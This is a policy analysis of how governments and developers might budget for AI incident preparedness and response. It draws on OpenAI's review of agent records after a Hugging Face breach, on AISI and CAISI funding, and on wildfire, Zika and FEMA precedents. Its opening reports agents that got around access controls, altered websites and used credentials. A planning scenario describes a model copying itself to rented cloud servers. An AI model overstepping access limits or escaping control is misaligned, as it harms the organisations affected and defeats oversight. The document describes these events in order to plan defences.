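After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching its old records for other times its agents had done things they shouldn't have. TechSpot reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. This is one of the few AI incidents for which a developer has published a running cost. By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

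*50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the review works. OpenAI goes through the records month by month, starting with the most recent. AI models search for episodes in which agents changed websites, got around access controls or used passwords and other credentials. Several rounds of automated checks narrow the results, and employees then spend between 45 minutes and several days examining each remaining case. After about a month, OpenAI had found nothing as serious as the Hugging Face breach, but it expected to find more cases.

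At a constant $500,000 a day, the review would cost $15 million over 30 days and $90 million over 180 days. After 118 days, it would have cost as much as CNAS's estimate for a year of a 100-person CAISI. These are minimum figures, since the daily cost is "more than" $500,000 and OpenAI plans to add computing power as it goes. The length is also uncertain, since The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* says only that the company expects the review to take months.

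The total includes, or sits alongside, several kinds of work that belong in different budgets.

| Work | Budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach | Response | It investigates a known incident |
| Examining a suspicious case from the records | Response | There is now a particular incident to investigate |
| Notifying organisations | Response | It lets them limit the damage |
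| Searching the records for unknown cases | Preparedness, though disputable | It is late detection, with no particular incident yet |
| Checking whether new safeguards work | Preparedness | It reduces the risk of future incidents |
| Expanding monitoring and separating test environments | Preparedness | The improvements will outlast the incident |

The notifications count as response even though some may prove unnecessary. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, notes that a notice does not confirm a break-in or a theft of private data. OpenAI sends one even when it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. A fund that paid only for confirmed breaches would discourage such warnings. The Australian deed avoids this problem by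 counting a "reasonably held suspicion" of disease as an incident.

The expanded monitoring is the clearest example of preparedness. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It did not monitor every task in which a model used tools, and the new system covers more of them. Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The breach prompted this spending, but OpenAI will need the system every year.

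The search for unknown cases is the hardest cost to classify, and probably the largest. There is a good argument for calling it response, because OpenAI would not be doing it without the Hugging Face breach and will stop when it reaches the oldest records. On a simple reading of the incremental-cost test, nearly all of the $500,000 a day is response.

The Australian rules suggest the opposite. Members can share the cost of surveys that establish how far a known outbreak has spread, if the surveys are in the approved plan. But when a state finds a new case with no link to the first outbreak, that state alone pays for the early investigation. By this logic, following the Hugging Face agents through OpenAI's records is response, while looking for unrelated misbehaviour in other months is detection, which OpenAI should have been doing all along. OpenAI needs to search some of the archive now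 because nobody monitored those tasks closely enough at the time.

On balance, the search for unknown cases is better labeled as preparedness, because that keeps a developer from treating years of missing monitoring as one very large emergency. Applying that label retrospectively would be harsh, since nobody had agreed beforehand on a baseline for OpenAI's monitoring. If the search accounts for 80% of the cost of a $90 million review, the choice of label moves $72 million from one budget to the other. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would show the real share.

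It is also unclear how much of the $500,000 a day is new spending. It works out to roughly $3 an hour for each of the 7,000 chips, so computing power could plausibly account for all of it. If OpenAI rented the chips for the review, the cost is new spending. If it already had them and took them from other work, most of the sum is the value of that work, and a fund that followed the Australian rule would reimburse much less.

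### When the same people do both jobs

Even when the budgets are separate, the people who understand a model well enough to test it are often the ones a developer needs when the model misbehaves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced models, to assess the agents' behaviour. Irregular had to pause its tests while it dealt with its own incident.

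Suppose an agency has 20 specialists who test models and cost $12 million a year, or $600,000 each, which is close to the cost per head in CNAS's estimate for CAISI. An incident takes 12 of them for two months. Testing capacity falls by 60% during those months, and the agency loses 10% of its testing for the year. Under the incremental-cost test, the preparedness budget still pays the 12 specialists' ordinary salaries, which come to $1.2 million for the two months. The response budget pays for their overtime and for replacements, if the agency can find any. If it can't, the preparedness budget will look untouched in the accounts, even though $1.2 million of it paid for work on the incident instead of testing.

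The most obvious remedy is to have each specialist record the hours spent on the incident on a timesheet, so that the agency can charge them to the right budget. Timesheets provide the evidence needed to pay overtime from a fund, and they show how much testing the incident has displaced. But people working through an emergency tend to fill them in late and from memory, and a manager can assign doubtful hours to whichever budget has money left. Timesheets are worth the trouble during an incident, when the agency can open a separate code for it, but probably not all year round.

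A simpler method is to charge a fixed share of the team's cost to each budget. The agency might charge 80% of the team's $12 million annual cost to preparedness and 20% to response. This avoids paperwork and gives the team a steady income, but the split will be wrong in most years. In a quiet year, the response budget pays $2.4 million for testing, which is preparedness work. In a year when the team spends half its time on incidents, response work costs $6 million, and the preparedness budget covers $3.6 million of it. The agency could correct the split after a bad year, but it would need timesheets to do so.

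Both methods divide the cost of the same 20 people. Adding people requires a surge roster, which is a list of outside specialists who have trained for incidents and can join at short notice. Animal health has working examples. *International arrangements emergency animal disease outbreaks*, from Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, describes a reserve through which Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States can lend each other staff during an outbreak. Private vets can also join a response within Australia, but they have no legal obligation to do so, according to the department's *Engagement of private veterinarians*.

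A roster for AI would face two difficulties that matter less for vets. First, most people with the right skills work for developers, and a company may not want a competitor's employees reading its internal records. Confidentiality agreements would help, but a government might do better to recruit from universities, security firms and allied testing institutes. Second, several developers may need help at once, because companies that use the same testing firm or software can all have an emergency on the same day. OpenAI noted that the Irregular test environment was also involved in incidents at other AI companies. This is less of a problem for the six countries that share vets, because foot-and-mouth disease is unlikely to reach all of them in the same month.

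For people on the roster, training, security checks and any retainer that commits them to respond are preparedness costs, while their wages during an incident are response costs. An agency that can't afford a full roster could at least set a minimum number of testers who must keep testing during an incident unless someone outside the team approves moving them. In the example, a minimum of ten would let the agency send only ten specialists to the incident instead of 12, so it would have to find the other two elsewhere.

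## What governments now spend on AI preparedness, and how the sum is set

The public bodies that would have to keep testing models during an emergency have modest budgets. The British government plans to spend £60 million on AISI in 2026/27, and CAISI, its American counterpart, received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Politicians in both countries announced or proposed large increases during 2026.

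### AISI's four-year plan

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is funded through the department's budget. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. The figure for 2025/26 was £66 million, so funding would fall by 9% in the first year and then stay flat, with no adjustment for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

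A four-year plan still helps AISI a lot, because its main cost is staff and it can offer a researcher a post for several years and expect to be able to pay the salary. Long plans are normal in Britain. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and their capital budgets until 2029-30.

The money is less secure than the length of the plan suggests. DSIT gives AISI its own line in the published figures but describes them as planned budgets, a weaker commitment than a ring-fence. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million is also part of a £2 billion sum for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which pays for research computing and a unit to back British AI companies as well. A minister who wanted more money for either of those could try to take it from AISI's share.

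DSIT also transferred a net £65 million to other departments in 2025-26, slightly more than AISI is due to get in a year. It used Budget Exchange, a procedure for moving money between years, to adjust the budgets of a rural mobile network and a life-sciences manufacturing fund. There is no sign that AISI lost money, but these procedures are routine and could apply to its budget too. The later years of the plan may also change, since HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a future spending review.

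### What the October 2026 Budget added

The Chancellor presented that Budget on 28 October 2026. Four days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had listed the first four items in the table. The fifth comes from *Budget comments* in the trade publication Professional Security.

| Item | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million, on top of its existing budget | Testing and research |
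| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Defence against biological threats |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Defence against cyberattacks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defence against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents |

The Treasury announcement does not say what period the first four sums cover, although it does for some smaller ones, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economics of AI. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade association techUK, describes the Cyber Shield money as paying for a "first phase", which suggests that more will be needed.

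For AISI, the period over which the money arrives matters about as much as the amount. If the whole £120 million arrived in one year, the institute's budget would triple to £180 million and then drop back to £60 million. Spread evenly over the last three years of the existing plan, the same sum would raise the budget to £100 million a year. AISI could hire permanent staff if the money were spread out, but if it came all at once, the institute would probably have to spend much of it on equipment, computing power and short contracts.

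techUK counts more than £415 million for "AI security", which matches the total of the first four rows. About £295 million of that, or 71%, is for defence, and much of it would be useful in a world without dangerous AI. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, all of which would help in a natural pandemic. (OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million in model credits to the laboratory, which are not public money.) The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks, and £25 million of its budget is a challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators, so it is partly industrial policy. Only AISI's £120 million pays mainly for studying the models themselves.

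The Budget item closest to incident response funding is the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security also reports £154 million for cyber defences, but that figure may include the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding it to the table could count the same money twice.

Even the £40 million is mostly preparedness money, because the unit will have to pay its investigators whether or not there are incidents that year. This would change only if the government held some of it back for emergencies.

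Planning for these incidents had barely begun when the government funded the unit. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were examining how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government warned that it would need new expertise, and that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies it is built to handle. It was also considering how to identify and report near misses. The £40 million is therefore unlikely to be based on a careful count of what the unit needs, though funding a unit before the plan is finished may be sensible when incidents are already happening.

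Older cyber budgets also combine the two kinds of work. The UK's Government Cyber Action Plan is backed by more than £210 million, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. The unit in charge checks how well departments manage their cyber risks, gives them direct support and coordinates the response to fast-moving incidents. The total does not separate out the money available for incident response.

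### CAISI's annual money

CAISI depends on annual appropriations. Its $10 million for fiscal 2026 is the same amount it received in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress describes the appropriation as "up to" $10 million, which would mean CAISI could receive less.

IFP nevertheless puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million. CAISI is spreading a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP adds half of it to the $10 million appropriation. The loan predates CAISI's current name and mandate and is for a narrower set of tasks, such as building evaluation tools and testing models, but IFP includes it because CAISI's current work overlaps with those tasks.

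Because of the loan, changes in CAISI's appropriation don't match changes in what it can spend. If Congress kept the appropriation at $10 million in fiscal 2027 and no new loan arrived, CAISI would have a third less to spend than in 2026. Doubling the appropriation to $20 million would give it only a third more than it had in 2026.

That $20 million a year is the amount in H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill to establish CAISI in law, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year and offered an amendment for that amount. He withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would require, although the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Enacting the bill would give CAISI a firmer legal footing but would not guarantee the money, because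 Congress normally authorises spending in one law and provides the funds through separate annual appropriations.

The figures for CAISI now range from $10 million to about $100 million.

| Annual sum | What it represents | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Enacted |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | CAISI's budget in fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | Approved by committee in June 2026 |
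| $26 million | IFP's "limited" CAISI | Estimate |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress |
| $59.2 million | CNAS's CAISI with 100 staff | Estimate |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI | Estimate |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's view of the need | Amendment withdrawn |

The president's request consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in AI. All of the money would go to testing and monitoring. The administration prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which IFP regards as markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. In the days that followed, according to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve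 called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the federal cyber-defence agency still had no access to Mythos.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose leaders could give it more money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP considers roughly 70% of it flexible. Moving 2% of the whole account would give CAISI about $22 million more. But a later NIST director could withdraw that money, so CAISI could not safely use it to hire permanent staff.

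IFP also suggests paying for one-time investments or extra capacity at short notice from the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund could help in an AI emergency, but it has no trigger for one, and CAISI would have to compete with the rest of the department for the money. Smaller options include lending staff between agencies and having other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI, but IFP thinks these would not be enough even for a limited CAISI.

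### Adding up the tasks

IFP calculated its $84 million figure by estimating the cost of work the government had already assigned to CAISI. It took the tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a Commerce Secretary announcement, sorted them into four groups and estimated how many staff each would need. It also consulted people at evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as AISI.

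IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, in line with NIST's ratio. It applies this rate to everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. Pay is an obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

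The four groups of tasks come to $52 million. IFP then adds leadership and support staff, plus 10% for overhead. Contractors add 10% of combined staff and overhead costs, and computing power adds 8%. The lower half of the table works backwards from $84 million using those percentages, assuming the four groups are all staff costs.

| Item | Cost per year | Approximate staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
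| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff (implied) | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Overhead (implied) | $6.5 million | |
| Contractors and grants (implied) | $7.1 million | |
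| Computing power (implied) | $5.7 million | |
| Total | $84.0 million | About 185 |

The first group pays for recruiting leading researchers, running hackathons and working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A limited CAISI would give up the hackathons and the DARPA work.

The second and largest group would build tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hidden backdoors in foreign models and vulnerability to deliberate attack. IFP keeps its staffing estimate conservative because people outside government can do much of the work. It thinks the team could usefully grow much larger, since testing for backdoors and resistance to attack is still an open research problem. It assigns few staff to tests of general ability, which companies already do well.

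IFP expects that CAISI could hire heavily at first and later move people to other work, because a finished test "can run for many years" before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, given that one round of model releases made the administration's budget request look out of date. If tests become outdated in a year or two, CAISI will have to keep rebuilding them, and the largest item in the budget will not shrink.

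The tests in the third group are slow to run. Staff have to try different tools and instructions to find the best a model can do, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or the question was faulty. The same group would also help to set up a centre through which banks, utilities and others could warn each other about AI-enabled attacks.

The estimate's clearest link to emergencies is in the fourth group, where an equipped CAISI would help write AI incident response into industry standards and a limited one could not afford to. In both versions, CAISI would prepare other organisations to respond but would have no money set aside to handle an incident itself. Its implied computing budget of $5.7 million also leaves little slack. It would last about 11 days at the rate OpenAI spends on reviewing its agents' past activity, which is more than $500,000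 a day.

By this reconstruction, IFP's CAISI costs about $454,000 per employee, compared with $592,000 in CNAS's estimate. At CNAS's rate, 185 staff would cost about $110 million. Obernolte's $100 million therefore falls within the range implied by the two think tanks' assumptions, although this may be a coincidence.

The main weakness of costing assigned tasks is that the list may be wrong. The AI Action Plan recommends tasks but does not legally require them, and it does not base them on a study of what an emergency would demand. This method provides no money for a hotline or a team of resident auditors, both of which Wasil and colleagues want, unless somebody has already assigned the job. IFP's $84 million estimate also covers only one centre. It assumes that agencies such as the Department of Energy will help build tests for biological and nuclear dangers, but excludes their share of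 the cost.

### Starting from the emergencies

Capability-based planning starts with what could go wrong and works out what a government must be able to do about it. American and British emergency planners already use it for other threats, and Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI in 2026. They built the first three steps below, and a government would have to add the last two to produce a budget.

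1. Planners collect a varied set of scenarios. For each class of threat, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no distinctions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, which allows up to eight per class. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the AI system was concentrated in few hands, and whether the system acted without human approval.
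2. They list capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power".
3. They rate every capability against every scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could manage it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much it would help and how much harm it could do to others.
4. They audit what their own government can already do, which reveals the gaps.
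5. They estimate the cost of filling each gap.

One scenario involves an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and what legal power it would need to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is, which is the method's main attraction for AI, where experts disagree enormously about likelihood. Britain's usual risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year, so it can miss new dangers.

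A varied set of scenarios also protects against preparing for the wrong version of a disaster. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Planning from scenarios can also skew priorities. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the federal government's capability list concerned terrorism, which tilted the list towards it, and planners kept using those scenarios long after the threats had changed.

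Depending on its goals, a government might prioritise capabilities that help in the most scenarios without causing serious harm, those that can stop a crisis outright, or those that matter only in the worst cases. In the pilot, most of these rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%, the highest share. A government that bought only the broadly useful capabilities might therefore be well coordinated but unable to stop a crisis.

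The pilot also found that existing institutions could handle some of the response to biological and cyber threats, but much less of the response to loss of control. If that is right, loss of control deserves a larger share of new preparedness money than the British Budget seems to give it, since most of the £415 million strengthens biological and cyber defences. The ratings are too limited to confirm this. A full exercise would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations, and the researchers suggest dividing these among many experts, with some overlap to check whether they agree.

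### Turning gaps into a budget

IFP's staff cost can be used to fill in the missing prices. Suppose a government finds four capabilities essential in a loss-of-control scenario and compares the staff it needs for them with the staff it has. The staffing numbers are invented.

| Capability | Staff needed | Staff in place | Gap | Yearly cost at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the response | 10 | 6 | 4 | $1.4 million |
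| Establishing what the AI system did | 30 | 12 | 18 | $6.3 million |
| Cutting off its computing power | 20 | 2 | 18 | $6.3 million |
| Acting jointly with allies | 8 | 4 | 4 | $1.4 million |
| Total | 68 | 24 | 44 | $15.4 million |

If the legislature provides $10 million, the government can fill three of the four gaps for $9.1 million, and might leave out the team that cuts off computing power. But the response in this scenario needs all four capabilities, so it would still fail, and the $9.1 million would be useful only to the extent that the other three help in other scenarios. The government would do better to find the remaining $5.4 million, or to spend the $10 million on a different threat for which it can fill every gap.

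This is a problem because legislatures usually settle on a number by compromise. A committee choosing between $20 million and $100 million may pick a figure in between, which can easily pay for most of several responses without fully funding any of them. A list of capabilities and their costs would at least show the committee which amounts would fund a complete set.

Capability-based planning cannot establish whether the complete set is worth $15.4 million. That depends on how likely the scenario is and how much the set would reduce the loss, and the method deliberately excludes estimates of likelihood. IFP's method cannot establish whether its $84 million is worth spending either, because IFP assumes the assigned tasks are worth doing. IFP compares the sum with the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which shows that the government can afford it but not what it would achieve.

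Neither method produces a figure for the response budget. Both estimate the cost of people and equipment that a government keeps ready, but the cost of responding to an incident depends on how long it lasts and how far it spreads. A planner could estimate that cost from the same scenarios by working out how many extra specialists, how much rented computing power and how many weeks each response would need.

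## How emergencies drain preparedness budgets, and the rules that stop it

American officials have taken or frozen preparedness money for wildfires, epidemics and natural disasters, under different rules in each case. AI has no such history yet, so these three cases are the best available evidence about which rules would protect the budget of a body like AISI or CAISI once a serious incident begins.

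### Wildfire: fighting this year's fires with prevention money

The US Forest Service fights fires on its 193 million acres of national forest, and also thins trees and clears undergrowth there to make future fires less severe. The Department of the Interior does the same on its own land. For decades, both agencies asked Congress each year for the average cost of firefighting over the previous ten years. When costs are rising, that average is too low. The Forest Service's firefighting costs exceeded that average in eight of the ten years from fiscal 2007 to 2016, according to *Wildfire Suppression Spending*, a report for Congress (Hoover and Lindsay, 2017).

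The firefighting money tended to run out in late summer, near the end of the American fiscal year on 30 September. The agencies then took what they needed from their other programmes, a practice that Congress had allowed since fiscal 1989 and that became known as fire borrowing. *Wildfire Suppression* (2004), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the two agencies moved more than $2.7 billion this way from 1999 to 2003 and that Congress repaid about 80% of it.

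Some of the borrowed money would have reduced the danger from later fires. The agencies delayed or cancelled projects to clear fuel from forests and put off buying firefighting equipment. They also postponed training courses in wildfire management, according to The Record-Courier's *Audit feds take from fire prevention programs*. Repayment usually came in a later year, and the Forest Service often spent it on different projects. Even a short delay could be expensive, and the service paid an extra $195,000 for one property in Arizona because it had to wait. Staff learned to sign contracts early in the year, before anyone could take the money. The agencies did not consistently track these effects across the country, so the total loss is unknown.

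Besides fire borrowing, firefighting took a growing share of the budget before the fire season began, because each expensive year raised the ten-year average and Congress did not raise the agency's total to match. Between fiscal 2014 and 2015, the firefighting budget grew by $115 million and other programmes lost the same amount, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations*. Fire took 16% of the agency's budget in 1995 and 52% in 2015. The number of staff managing the forests fell from about 18,000 in 1998 to fewer than 11,000 in 2015, while the fire staff more than doubled to over 12,000.

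The agency published those figures to argue for a new way of funding firefighting, but Hoover and Lindsay also find 52% for 2015, and 61% for 2016. Both counts include training and equipping fire crews, which is preparedness. Firefighting operations alone averaged 28% of the agency's budget over the ten years to 2017. A rule against transfers would not have reduced this slower loss, because Congress approved it every year in the ordinary budget.

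### Why the FLAME reserve failed

Congress tried to end fire borrowing with the FLAME Act of 2009, which gave each agency a reserve for firefighting. An agency could draw on its reserve for a large or dangerous fire, or when its ordinary firefighting money was within 30 days of running out. The act banned borrowing from other programmes until the reserve was empty.

The reserve was usually empty before the year ended. In the reserve's early years, the agencies requested an ordinary budget and a reserve that together equalled the ten-year average, the amount they would previously have requested for firefighting alone. Congress had therefore divided the same money between two accounts. The Forest Service figures for three bad years come from Hoover and Lindsay and exclude emergency money that Congress added separately.

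| Fiscal year | Ten-year average | Ordinary firefighting budget plus reserve | Firefighting cost | Taken from other programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $855 million | $538 million + $315 million | $1,437 million | $440 million |
| 2013 | $931 million | $510 million + $299 million | $1,357 million | $505 million |
| 2015 | $1,012 million | $708 million + $303 million | $1,713 million | $700 million |

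A reserve of about $300 million could not close gaps of this size, and the ban on borrowing lapsed as soon as the reserve was spent. The ban could hardly have continued, because the Forest Service was not going to let a fire burn towards a town to protect its trail budget.

Congress also used up money that could have reduced the Forest Service's later borrowing. In the 2010 fire season, the agency spent about $513 million less on firefighting than Congress had provided. Congress then cancelled $400 million of the agency's wildfire money in fiscal 2011 and counted $240 million of earlier funds towards the 2012 budget. Together, these came to $640 million, more than the $440 million the agency had to borrow in 2012. A reserve for expensive years has to be kept through years of low spending, when the unspent balance looks like waste.

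### The 2018 fix

A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Wildfire Suppression Spending* reports that the two agencies spent about $2.9 billion on firefighting in fiscal 2017, a record at the time. In 2018 Congress passed a new arrangement, which took effect in fiscal 2020. It had to account for legal limits on discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress votes on each year. Under those limits, an extra dollar for firefighting generally meant a dollar less for something else.

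The arrangement works as follows.

1. Congress funds ordinary firefighting at a fixed base of $1.011 billion for the Forest Service and $384 million for Interior. These figures are the ten-year averages from the president's 2015 budget request.
2. If it does so, it may put more money into a separate reserve without counting that money towards the spending limits. The maximum was $2.25 billion in fiscal 2020 and rises by $100 million a year to $2.95 billion in fiscal 2027.
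3. The agencies may draw on the reserve only when their ordinary firefighting money has run out.
4. Money left in the reserve carries over to the next year.

Congress has provided the maximum every year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026). In fiscal 2026, the base and the reserve totaled $4.244 billion.

The reserve is sized to cover bad years, and the fixed base prevents a gradual squeeze on forest management. Because the base no longer rises with the average cost of firefighting, an expensive season does not shrink the next year's forest management budget. Taxpayers for Common Sense wants Congress to recalculate the base from recent costs. That would make the budget reflect current firefighting costs more accurately, but it would also reduce the money left for forest management unless Congress raised the agencies' totals.

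The deal kept the Forest Service from taking money from its other accounts, according to *Forest Service nears a return to 'fire borrowing' unless Congress acts* (Heller, 2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense thinks it is too early to call the problem solved. The Forest Service can still legally transfer money, and the agencies have not consistently published the reports on the reserve that the law requires. The reserve also doesn't give anyone a reason to fight fires more cheaply.

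In September 2026, senators from three western states warned that some agencies had already spent more than 70% of a firefighting budget of roughly $6 billion, according to KCBX's *California senators say federal firefighters are almost out of money* (2026). The $6 billion is well above what Congress provided for the year, so it may include carried-over balances or other fire money. Having about 30% left with two weeks or so remaining in the fiscal year does not seem like an emergency, though the fire season continues into the autumn.

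Protecting prevention money from firefighting has not guaranteed more prevention. The Breakthrough Journal's *U.S. Wildfire Mitigation Funding Hit New Highs in 2024, Now What?* reports that Congress cut regular funding for clearing fuel when large one-off sums for the same work began arriving in fiscal 2022. Part of the cut was an accounting change that moved salaries to another budget line, but the rest looks like what critics of earmarking predict, which is that earmarked money replaces general funding. The Forest Service treated 3.3 million acres in 2025, less than in 2024 and short of its target of 3.6 million. Breakthrough Journal attributes the slow progress partly to staff losses and reorganisation, which a firefighting reserve would not prevent.

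The 2018 arrangement covers spending only through fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. In January 2026, Heller reported that lawmakers had not agreed on how or when to extend it. If they let it lapse and provide no other reserve, the Forest Service's quickest way to pay for firefighting in a bad August would again be to use its remaining power to transfer money.

### Zika: taking money from state preparedness grants

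In 2016 the Obama administration asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause serious birth defects. Congress did not act, and in March the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced it would take about $44 million from Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants (National Association of County and City Health Officials, 2016). These grants pay for state and local staff, laboratories, supplies and exercises for any kind of health emergency.

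The White House moved $589 million to Zika from other programmes, mostly from Ebola funds, according to WGBH's *Health departments cut programs while awaiting Zika funding* (2016). The leftover Ebola money served as the emergency reserve that Congress had not created. The $44.25 million taken from preparedness grants was only about 7.5% of the total moved, and 2.3% of what the administration had asked Congress for.

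The loss was more serious for health departments. Some lost as much as 9% of their award, according to *Battle over money for Zika hurting public health emergency funds* (Becker's Hospital Review). New York City lost $1.1 million, and a deputy city commissioner expected to cut jobs. She said the grant paid for laboratory and disease-surveillance staff, whom the city would have needed if Zika had spread there. Expected changes in Minnesota included stocking less emergency medication and holding fewer exercises (Minnesota Counties, 2016).

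About a third of state health departments expected layoffs, according to the survey in NACCHO's *Impact of the Redirection of PHEP Funding to Support Zika Response* (2016). The survey took place in April, a month after the announcement, so it mostly recorded what departments expected, not what happened. It would still have counted a layoff that a department later avoided by leaving a post empty or finding local money. The organisations behind the survey also represented the officials who had lost the money.

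Congress passed a Zika funding law, and CDC used it to restore the full $44.25 million, according to the American Hospital Association. The money arrived in the autumn, after the summer mosquito season. The preparedness programme lost no money in the end, but a department that had let a laboratory technician go in May would have had to recruit and train another one.

### The Disaster Relief Fund and BRIC

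FEMA, the federal disaster agency, uses the Disaster Relief Fund to pay for current emergencies and the long rebuilding after earlier ones. The fund is also a reserve for future disasters. Unspent money stays in it from year to year, and Congress usually adds more when the balance runs low, as Hoover and Lindsay explain.

FEMA can also use the fund for preparedness. A 2018 law allows it to set aside up to 6% of its estimated spending on major disasters for a grant programme called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which helps states and towns build projects such as floodwalls and safer sewage plants. If that estimate were $20 billion, BRIC could receive up to $1.2 billion. A terrible year for disasters can therefore increase the money for prevention, whereas a terrible fire year reduced it.

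That connection does not help when the fund itself runs short. If Congress has not added money in time, FEMA switches to "immediate needs funding", under which it keeps paying for urgent, life-saving work but postpones new commitments to longer-term projects, including rebuilding and mitigation, until the balance recovers. Unless the delay is short, it affects a town waiting for a flood barrier in much the same way as a transfer would. A rule against transfers would not prevent the delay, because FEMA postpones the spending without moving the money to another programme.

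BRIC's worst setback came from a political decision. In April 2025, FEMA cancelled the programme, calling it "wasteful and ineffective". This halted roughly $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records that the cancellation covered every award from 2020 to 2023, including $882 million that Congress had provided in a separate infrastructure law. Two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for the president in 2024. This fits the evidence that voters seldom punish cuts to preparedness, or at least suggests that the administration did not expect them to.

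The neighbouring towns of Aberdeen and Hoquiam in Washington State lost an $84 million grant for levees that would protect 5,100 properties. The whole project would cost $160.5 million. The state had promised $35.5 million, according to The Daily World's *FEMA required to restore billions in disaster mitigation funding* (2026), so without the grant the towns were $125 million short.

Twenty states sued in July 2025. On 5 August, federal judge Richard Stearns barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else while the case continued. On 11 December he ruled that ending the programme was unlawful because Congress had appropriated the money specifically for these grants (Minnesota Lawyer, 2025). FEMA argued that it had never ended BRIC and was still deciding whether to end or revise it.

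FEMA did not appeal before the 9 February 2026 deadline, but it did not restart the programme either. Agency officials told reporters they had seen no steps to revive it, according to Mother Jones' *Federal program that helps cities prep for disaster stays frozen* (2026). FEMA's parent department also required its secretary's approval for any expense above $100,000, which slowed every kind of mitigation and recovery spending.

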